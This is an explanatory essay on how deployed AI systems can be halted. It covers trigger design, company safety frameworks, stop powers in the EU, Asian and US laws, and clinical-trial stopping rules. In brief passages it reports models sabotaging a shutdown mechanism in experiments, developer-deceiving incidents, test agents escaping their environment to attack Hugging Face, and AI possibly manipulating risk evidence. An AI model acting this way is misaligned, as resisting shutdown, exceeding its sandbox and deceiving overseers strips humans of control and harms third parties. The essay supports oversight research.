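# Halting conditions for deployed AI systems: which triggers work and how irreversible harm is judged

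## What is a halting condition, and what does it take to stop an AI system in use?

A halting condition is a rule, set in advance, for halting an AI system already in use when specified evidence appears. A halt can be any pause, restriction, withdrawal, shutdown or rollback (replacing the running version with an earlier one). The rule may bind the provider, which develops or supplies the system, or the deployer, the business or public body that puts it to use. These are often different organisations, which complicates halting.

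Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have emergency stops of this sort. AI systems need them partly because many problems appear only after release. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for AI developers, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) explain that testers miss things and that a released model can become more capable as users find new tools and methods for it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, without retraining the model. Home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes suddenly work, and before long someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government.

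### The parts of the rule

Suppose an electricity supplier runs a customer-service chatbot and adopts the following rule (the numbers are invented):

> Each day, reviewers read 500 randomly chosen chatbot conversations. If more than 10 contain a wrong statement about what a customer owes, the head of customer service switches off the chatbot's billing answers within an hour and sends customers with billing questions to staff. The chatbot resumes answering billing questions once the compliance department has seen a corrected version make no more than 5 such errors in 500 test conversations.

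A halting rule needs six parts to work: what is measured, the threshold, who decides, what is halted, how fast, and what permits a restart (the resumption condition).

Without a defined measurement, the supplier could count complaints instead of reviewed conversations and get a very different number, since customers who hear that they owe nothing rarely complain. Without a threshold, someone can argue each day that the few errors the reviewers found are normal. If nobody is assigned to decide, the reviewers tell the supplier, the supplier asks the software company, and the software company waits for instructions.

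The scope of the halt matters because a manager whose only option is to turn off the whole chatbot would also cut off people reporting power failures, and will probably hesitate for that reason. Without a deadline, a halt that is supposed to happen "promptly" may not happen until after the monthly bills go out. Without a resumption condition, the chatbot either stays off indefinitely or staff turn it back on once things are quiet, without having fixed anything.

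A worked example from O'Brien and colleagues shows how hard it is to specify every part of a halting condition. The feared harm is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, moving everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The example covers measurement, scope and restart, at least in outline, but it has no deadline and the outcome depends on a meeting. The framework tells developers to settle decision-making authority in their response plans, but lets them choose how to divide it.

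It also separates automatic triggers from manual ones. An automatic filter has to block pathogen instructions before they reach the user, because a human reviewer would act too late. People still need the power to act when something goes wrong that no threshold covers. Companies can give that power to many people. On Toyota's production line, for example, any operator could pull a cord to pause the work.

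### Kinds of halt

The framework dates from September 2023, when large language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, later put it. Its list of possible halts is still useful. The mildest restrict users. A provider can block particular people or groups, or keep an "allowlist" of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Others limit volume, such as the number of prompts per hour. Restrictions on capabilities and features include filtering outputs, reducing the amount of text a model can handle at once, and preventing it from setting itself new sub-goals. A provider can also forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model's access to outside tools. The framework lists rollback as a fallback for customers who cannot do without a service.

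The most drastic options shut the system down. A provider may take a model off the market, cut power to the machines that host it, or destroy it along with its data. It may also bar the model's return until independent reviewers approve. If nobody is sure that reverting to the previous version would remove the fault, the provider may withdraw earlier versions too.

All of this depends on the provider controlling access. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their restrictions then become largely unenforceable.

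### Halting a system versus delaying one

Halting conditions are easy to confuse with "if-then commitments", a better-known kind of promise that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release until it does. His main example is a model able to coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

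A halting condition stops a service that already has customers, based mostly on what the system is doing in use, while a capability line stops a project or a launch, based on tests of what a model could do. The two overlap when a provider discovers after launch that a released model has crossed a capability line.

Most of the effort so far has gone into the earlier stage. Anthropic published the first company framework of the if-then type, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Regulators who use computing power as a trigger also focus on this stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared threshold regimes in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them count the computation used to train a model. None attaches an obligation to the computation used to run it, although developers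 can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools.

Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, which may be too hard to foresee and may be better handled by noticing and reacting. Wrong electricity bills are a harm of this kind. A halting condition could help with such harms, but only if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as noticing them.

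### Why commit in advance?

If a company waits until a problem arises to decide whether to halt a system, the decision gets harder the longer the system has been running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either system yet, and they worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once other businesses had built on them. After a year of service, a halt can break customers' software, reduce revenue and send customers to a competitor. A manager who would have readily stopped the system in its first week now has good reasons to ask for another month of data.

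People are also bad at abandoning things they have started. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives and found a strong bias towards carrying on with failing new products. Of the five remedies they tried, bringing in a new person to make the stop decision worked best, slightly ahead of committing to a predetermined rule. Better information did little, as did asking executives to commit, at launch, to stopping rules of their own making. None of the five removed the bias completely.

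This is awkward for AI companies, because a rule that a provider writes for itself looks a lot like the remedy that barely helped. The exercises were about product launches, not harm to the public, so the results may not carry over fully. But the executives kept spending on failing products even though their own firm bore the losses, and the pull towards carrying on is presumably no weaker when the losses fall on somebody else.

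Customers and regulators can rely on a halting condition only if they would find out about a breach. If only the electricity supplier sees the daily error count, it can let an eleventh error pass without anyone outside knowing. Publishing the count or giving an auditor access to the conversations would make such a breach visible. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment primer favors outside auditors and eventually regulation, and warns against expecting voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. It also suggests an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. This clause would make a breach harder to identify, because outsiders can rarely tell how close a rival is.

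One objection to all this is that fixed rules become outdated when the technology changes quickly. Anthropic gave the most detailed version of this objection in February 2026, when it replaced some of its hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself on. In the two and a half years since its first policy, models had gone from chatting to browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks alone. The capability levels it had fixed in advance proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were already available by the time they finished.

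This carries over only partly to systems in use. Anthropic was trying to forecast the dangers of models that did not yet exist, whereas the electricity supplier is counting mistakes its chatbot has already made. That count stays meaningful when a new model comes out, but the list of things worth counting can become outdated. If the chatbot gains the power to issue refunds, for example, a rule about wrong statements does not cover the new danger. The supplier therefore needs a way to revise its rule. Reviewing it every six months, or whenever the chatbot gains a new function, is ordinary maintenance, but changing it on the day the count reaches ten lets the people the rule was supposed to bind decide whether to stop the chatbot.

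### Four questions about any stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the popular image of a kill switch hides most of the problem, and begins with a simple example, the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone was allowed to press it. He died ten days later.

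Perez, a law professor, asks four questions of any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system:

- What can technically be interrupted, at what point, how quickly, and with what damage from the stop itself? (Cutting power to a chemical plant in mid-reaction can cause the very release that the operators fear.)
- Who has the authority to stop what, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough?
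- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop?

The electricity supplier's rule answers most of these questions but handles the last one poorly. Customers who were quoted a wrong amount may know it days before any reviewer opens their conversation, yet the rule doesn't count their complaints. Perez gives a starker example, in which an AI agent controlling a connected oven lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account with the service. The child can see the fire but has no way to stop the agent.

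With AI agents, the answers to the four questions also tend to be different parties. The organisation with the authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, the people who notice the danger may have neither, and the company best able to act may be earning money from keeping the system running. If that company also decides whether the evidence is sufficient, the rule has what Perez calls a self-judging trigger.

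### Where a running agent can be stopped

Suppose the supplier now upgrades its chatbot to an agent that can pay refunds, send letters and change payment plans. The model still only produces text. When it produces a request for a refund, an ordinary program that holds the passwords to the payment system carries it out. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt such a system, and interrupting it at any one of them leaves something running.

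| Where the halt takes effect | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | The model, for all its other users; the program too, if it restarts elsewhere |
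| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in operation, since export controls govern only their acquisition |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Everything outside the site; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Suppose the supplier's staff discover that the agent is paying refunds to the wrong people. The provider stops the model at their request, but forty payments already in the queue still go out. Revoking the agent's access to the payment system first might have stopped those payments, but the agent could then have tried to credit the same customers through the billing database. Cutting power to the server might destroy the records of who received what. An effective halt will probably involve several of these measures, in a sensible order,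 with at least two companies cooperating. In experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so the controls have to be where the agent cannot reach them.

Halting an agent at any of the six places does not reverse what it has already done. Payments have left the account, letters are in the post, and other systems have copied the altered records. Perez describes a trading agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, let alone stop it. Unwinding the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. For an agent, the entry under "what is halted" has to list the passwords to revoke and the servers to stop, and in what order. Someone must also be responsible for tracing the refunds and letters that went out before the halt took effect.

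## What do companies and laws now promise to stop?

Few laws require anyone to prepare a halt of this kind. Perez searched forty AI governance documents, including national laws, technical standards and company policies, for binding rules on halting a system. A rule counted if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required the provider to build in the means to do so. Seven documents contained such a rule: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, one law from Vietnam and one from California. Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for halting a system while it is running. The rest provide for suspending a service, blocking content or cancelling a customer's licence.

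"Seven in forty" exaggerates how often lawmakers have passed over the question, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving car under its transport code. Older laws like this usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots or agents.

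### The EU AI Act, step by step

Most of the Act's stopping rules concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring and credit, and systems built into regulated products such as lifts. Suppose a bank buys from a software company a system that scores loan applicants.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the software company to design the system so that a person at the bank can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar and bring it to "a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. One is easy to imagine for a loan scorer, since staff can assess the applications by hand, but much harder to imagine for an agent that has sent out half a batch of payments.

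Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the system according to the software company's instructions for use. If the bank has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its own use and notify the supplier and the national authority. Other banks can keep using the same system.

Under Article 20, the software company has a separate duty to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system once the company has reason to consider that it breaks the Act's requirements. A system that hurts people while meeting every requirement does not trigger this duty.

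Under Article 79, the national market surveillance authority (the body that polices unsafe products) can then order the company to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, and if it does too little, the authority must act itself. Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Both powers can apply to the bank's loan scorer because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. But no authority can operate the stop function itself, as Perez points out, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

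General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, have their own rule. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding stop rule in the survey that applies to the model itself. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are.

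As of December 2026, only the public half of this is in force. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. For uses such as loan scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Articles 79, 82 and 93 have no special date, so they follow the general one of 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties of general-purpose model providers also continue without delay, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

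An authority can already order a withdrawal, but the Act does not yet require the bank to suspend anything or the software company to supply a stop button. Article 79 is also of little use for now, because most of the requirements that a high-risk system could break do not apply yet.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the start date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. A loan scorer launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged might never need a stop button. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

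The same amendment did strengthen the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office is now the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. It has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and can inspect premises and impose daily penalties. But its procedures are slow. It must send a company its preliminary findings before it can rule that the company has broken the Act, and it has up to four months to say whether it will take a case referred by a national authority. That may be fast enough for a biased loan scorer, but an agent sending out wrong payments would have finished long before then.

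### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an emergency shutdown, which the EU's law does not. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though no particular agency has to. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law only allows the science minister to recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so a company could receive a lawful request that it has no means of carrying out.

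Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fill the gap. It lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research on building it.

In Vietnam, the main trigger is a serious incident. Under a law in force since March 2026, developers and providers must then fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require a suspension when it considers one necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts. Perez rates this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law in the survey. Its weakness is that someone usually has to be hurt before a system is stopped. For a transition period of 12 or 18 months, the authority can also suspend systems that were already running when the law took effect if they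 pose a risk of serious harm, which makes them temporarily easier to stop than new ones.

China designed its rules to control content. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the whole service, typically after warnings and public criticism, if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. A second set of rules, in force since July 2026, covers chatbots that imitate human companions. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" in one must limit its functions or stop the service, and must keep the relevant records. No other law in the survey requires anyone to preserve evidence when they stop a system.

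Most of these laws handle two of the six parts of a halting rule reasonably well, because they name someone who can act and something to stop. Their triggers are phrases such as "imminent harm" or "serious incident", with no measurement or threshold to define them. None of the laws specifies what a company must show before it can switch the system back on.

### Reports without brakes in the United States

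American law mostly requires companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Neither law empowers that authority to interrupt the model or specifies what it should do with the report.

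Federal policy adds no such power. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to new models before release. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which recommends audits and controls but does not mention halting. When the government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

The only binding stop rule that Perez found in the United States concerns the labelling of AI output. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer only has to be reported.

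Lawmakers have proposed stronger rules without success so far. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to write down their shutdown conditions in advance and consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill came close to making halting conditions compulsory, although each developer would have chosen its own.

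The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by letting the government decide when to halt a system. Large developers would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would also require companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records. It doesn't specify how long an order lasts or what would end it.

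A third proposal, California's PAUSE Act, would have paused individual conversations. If a user made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The twelve states with laws on companion chatbots require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but none requires the chatbot to stop replying.

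This halting condition is narrow, but it is the most fully specified among the American proposals, with a trigger, a threshold, a defined halt and a resumption condition. A sudden silence might itself distress someone in a crisis, so the bill would have forbidden operators to describe the pause as a punishment. But the moderator would have been the operator's own employee or agent. The legislature did not pass the bill.

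### What the companies promise

Company policies concentrate on models in development or awaiting release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) is typical. According to Perez, the company judges the risk that remains after safeguards before releasing a model, and holds back the release if that risk is unacceptable. The framework has no provisions for models already in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) contains a promise that also applies to development rather than use. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework's highest capability level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified matching safeguards.

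Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, is older and more general but more practical. It tells developers to describe how they would roll back a system and turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every user. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, the developer can discontinue it but never has to, and may instead fix the problem or stop advertising the system for that purpose.

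Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history. The first version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with them. Later versions, as GovAI describes them, committed Anthropic to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic then changed this promise.

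| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The pause commitment stayed. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, Anthropic would make a case that a model was far enough from the dangerous level. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level before reaching it. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The general pause commitment went. Promises to delay remained only in two scenarios that depend on competitors. |
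| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic tightened the definition of the capability level behind both scenarios. AI tools that merely keep overall progress steady do not count. |

Anthropic had been softening its trigger since 2024, well before the February 2026 rewrite that made headlines. It had practical reasons. Its best tests changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve a fixed set, and a fixed set could miss new dangers. But an outsider could check a fixed test more easily than a general argument that a model is safe enough.

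The two promises that remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automated research plausibly caused. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is as good.

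Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to hurry is greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if careful companies stop while others go ahead, the least careful company will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the best models.

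This reasoning is about a race to build models, and it works less well for systems already in use. Withdrawing a model that helps people make a weapon may achieve little if a rival already offers the same help. But switching off a model that has a fault of its own, such as deleting users' files, ends that harm whatever competitors are doing. The policy does not make this distinction, and Perez found no provision in it for stopping a model that is already running.

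People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change argued that Anthropic had always warned, in earlier versions, that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider also conceded that many readers had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. He concluded that everything now rests on trust, since Anthropic can rewrite the document at any time. Both accounts can be right, because a warning in the text allows a company to change its mind but does not help people who had planned around the main promise.

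### How the frameworks scored

AI companies commonly leave themselves discretion, as Anthropic does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Their standard for pausing is an if-then commitment. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, with a measurable level of protection, such as the share of dangerous requests its filters must block. The company should commit to pausing development or deployment if the protection falls short.

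Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the later steps depend on that definition. For major decisions such as pausing, most companies used wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. Several also measured their own risk against that of their competitors, so their standards could all decline together.

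These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's leading score is also out of date because it predates the February 2026 rewrite.

The vague wording has legal consequences. As Stelling and colleagues note, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promised to pause at a stated threshold could be caught breaking its promise, while one that promised only to consider pausing could keep its promise without pausing. A law that punishes broken promises without requiring any particular promise may therefore encourage companies to write weaker ones.

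### Who decides that the condition is met?

Nearly all of these arrangements have a self-judging trigger, meaning that the party that would have to stop decides whether to. Under the EU AI Act, the bank must suspend its loan scorer if it sees a risk that remains even when staff follow the instructions. But the software company wrote those instructions, the bank has no independent way of examining the system, and suspending it would slow lending. Under its own policy, Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead, whether its rivals' safety measures are strong, and whether its own arguments are good enough. It admits it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

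Perez counts only two risk triggers that do not depend on the regulated company: imminent harm to life or body in Korea's law, and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems. That count seems slightly strict, because Article 82 of the EU AI Act also lets an authority act on its own finding that a system is dangerous, even if the system meets every requirement. In practice, someone still has to alert the authority to the danger, and that will often be the company.

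The natural defence of leaving the decision to the developer is that only the developer knows enough to make it, and this argument has considerable merit. The developer designs the tests, sees the results first and understands them best. A bank or hospital that uses a model cannot look inside it, and regulators are only beginning to build the expertise to evaluate one. An official who misread an ambiguous test could shut down a useful service needlessly.

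Other industries faced the same problem and did not leave the decision to the manufacturer. An airline does not build its aircraft either, but it has its own engineers and flight data, so it can argue with the manufacturer on roughly equal terms. Airlines must also report dangerous occurrences, which an investigator independent of both airline and manufacturer can examine. Regulators still rely on what the companies know, but they can question it. Perez found no equivalent in any of the AI rules.

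Developers are also not always the first to know when their own systems cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Advanced models may make the developer's own knowledge less reliable. Anthropic's policy warns that, once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in response, but Perez objects that these are not much use if the system can tamper with the evidence being judged. The policy also concludes that third parties, rather than developers themselves, should probably decide which developers must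 argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

How much of the defence holds depends on the kind of trigger. When the trigger is a model's ability to help design a weapon, the developer's tests may be nearly all the evidence, and an outsider would need a lot of access and skill to overrule them. But an auditor with access to the records can count wrongly billed customers as well as anyone. The law can also require a company to share what it knows. The European Union's AI Office can now order companies to give it access to their systems, explain how they work and keep the relevant data, and it can bring in independent experts to help.

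Speed is a better argument for giving developers a role. A provider can cut off a model in minutes, while the EU's procedures take working days. This is a reason to allow and require developers to stop a system without waiting for permission, but not a reason to deny others the power to make it stop. The experiments with executives described earlier, in which a new decision-maker helped most, also support giving others that power.

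Perez describes designs for AI chips that work only as long as someone keeps renewing their permission to run, so that keeping a system running, rather than stopping it, would require a decision. Someone would still have to judge the evidence at each renewal, and if the developer granted its own renewals, it would still be judging its own system.

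## How can a threshold be set so that it responds to harm and not to chance?

Whoever judges the evidence will sometimes mistake bad luck for harm. Under the electricity supplier's rule, the supplier switches off the chatbot's billing answers if reviewers find more than 10 wrong answers in 500 conversations. Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 1%, the rate the supplier accepts for a restart. Reviewers would find an average of 5 errors a day, but on about one day in 75 they would find more than 10 by chance. The supplier would therefore switch off billing answers nearly five times a year even though the chatbot had not changed, and staff would probably soon ignore the rule.

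Raising the limit from 10 errors to 15 would cut the chance of a false halt to about 2% a year. But if the chatbot's error rate then doubled, the supplier would typically take about three weeks to notice, instead of two or three days. Any threshold involves a trade-off between false halts and late ones. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades because they have to decide when to stop a clinical trial.

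### Why frequent checks produce false alarms

A trial usually compares two treatments and ends with a statistical test. The test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. By convention, researchers take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm.

That 5% applies to one test at the end. Few researchers wait that long. As Peto, Pike and colleagues put it in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976), only someone with "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records" could run a trial for years without peeking. Each look gives chance another opportunity. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would find a "significant" difference between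 two identical treatments if they tested at 0.05 every time:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A company that keeps testing its chatbot's accumulated record indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually. If it tested every day, it would pass 1,000 tests in under three years.

Early results are especially unreliable because they come from few participants. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. About 40% of the way through, adding one participant to each group made the difference between them statistically significant, with 45 successes against 29. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but with many more participants it was no longer significant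 (p = 0.21).

### Three ways to correct for repeated looks

Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at about 5%. The three best-known corrections carry their inventors' names. For a trial with five looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-value below which researchers would stop at each one:

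| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary is equally strict at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is almost impossible to cross at first and ends close to the usual 0.05. Haybittle–Peto is the easiest to remember, though it holds the overall false-alarm rate at 5% only approximately. A later refinement, the alpha-spending function, lets researchers divide the 5% among looks at irregular times, without fixing the exact dates in advance.

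The choice of boundary can move a decision by years. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) re-examines a trial in which 350 breast cancer patients received either tamoxifen or no hormone treatment. The trial ran for ten years with no interim analysis. If the researchers had planned three looks at the data with Pocock's boundary, they would have stopped after four years, when 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen and 34 of 126 untreated patients had relapsed. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is stricter at early looks, they would have continued until year seven. By then 88 untreated patients had relapsed, 54 more than at year four, though tamoxifen would have prevented only some of those additional relapses.

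Skovlund still considers O'Brien–Fleming the better choice for survival data, because a treatment that looks worse in the first months sometimes turns out better in the long run. Pocock's boundary also reduces the chance of detecting a real effect, from 80% to 72% with five looks at the data, unless the researchers recruit about 20% more patients.

These are good reasons for patience when testing whether a drug works, but they are less persuasive for a newly launched AI system. People know least about the harm it does in its first weeks, when a company using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would hardly be able to react.

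### Less evidence for harm than for benefit

Trial designers often set a separate, lower boundary for harm. Under the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the data monitoring committee, the independent group that reviews the accumulating results, should require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit, because patient safety comes first. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance calls this the usual practice, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*.

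A trial of chloroquine and two other treatments required much weaker evidence to consider stopping for harm than for benefit. Its protocol, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, states the thresholds as z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from what chance would typically produce. At the first look, a quarter of the way through, the committee would consider stopping for harm at 2.37 and for benefit at 4.33. If a treatment made no difference, a harm signal that strong would appear at that look in about one in 110 trials, and a benefit signal that strong in about one in 130,000. The designers accepted more false alarms about harm because they were not trying to prove that the drugs were dangerous.

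Some trials require evidence of harm to be as strong as evidence of benefit before they stop. *CONFIRM*, a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab, uses a boundary of p < 0.001 in both directions. The reason given in its protocol is that a finding of harm must also be strong enough to convince other doctors and change their practice. That makes sense for a trial meant to settle a question for a whole profession. A company that pauses its own chatbot does not have to persuade other companies, and it can switch the chatbot back on if the alarm was false. Requiring less evidence for harm than for benefit therefore seems the better model for AI, except where a halt would itself put people in danger.

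*World Health Organization–Recommended Periodic Presumptive Treatment Versus Doxycycline Post-Exposure Prophylaxis* describes a trial in Kenya of antibiotics against sexually transmitted infections. The trial will end early if, at two consecutive six-monthly reviews, the rate of serious side effects exceeds 2% and is significantly higher than under standard care (p < 0.01). Requiring a second review prevents some false alarms but delays stopping by six months. The second review is weaker confirmation if it includes all the data from the first.

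### Why committees treat boundaries as guides

Crossing a boundary rarely stops a trial automatically. Ciolino and colleagues advise committees to treat boundaries as one piece of information among several, partly because how much harm is acceptable depends on how much good the treatment does. Heart attacks are expected in a trial of people who have already had one, but would be alarming in a trial of a behavioural programme for healthy people.

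Committees also have to act on dangers for which nobody set a boundary. The EARLY trial tested the drug atabecestat in people with the first biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, and its planners had set no formal boundary for benefit. The trial ended after 557 of 1,650 planned participants had joined, because some had developed seriously elevated liver enzymes. Researchers followed the participants for six more months and later confirmed that the drug had also worsened their thinking within three months.

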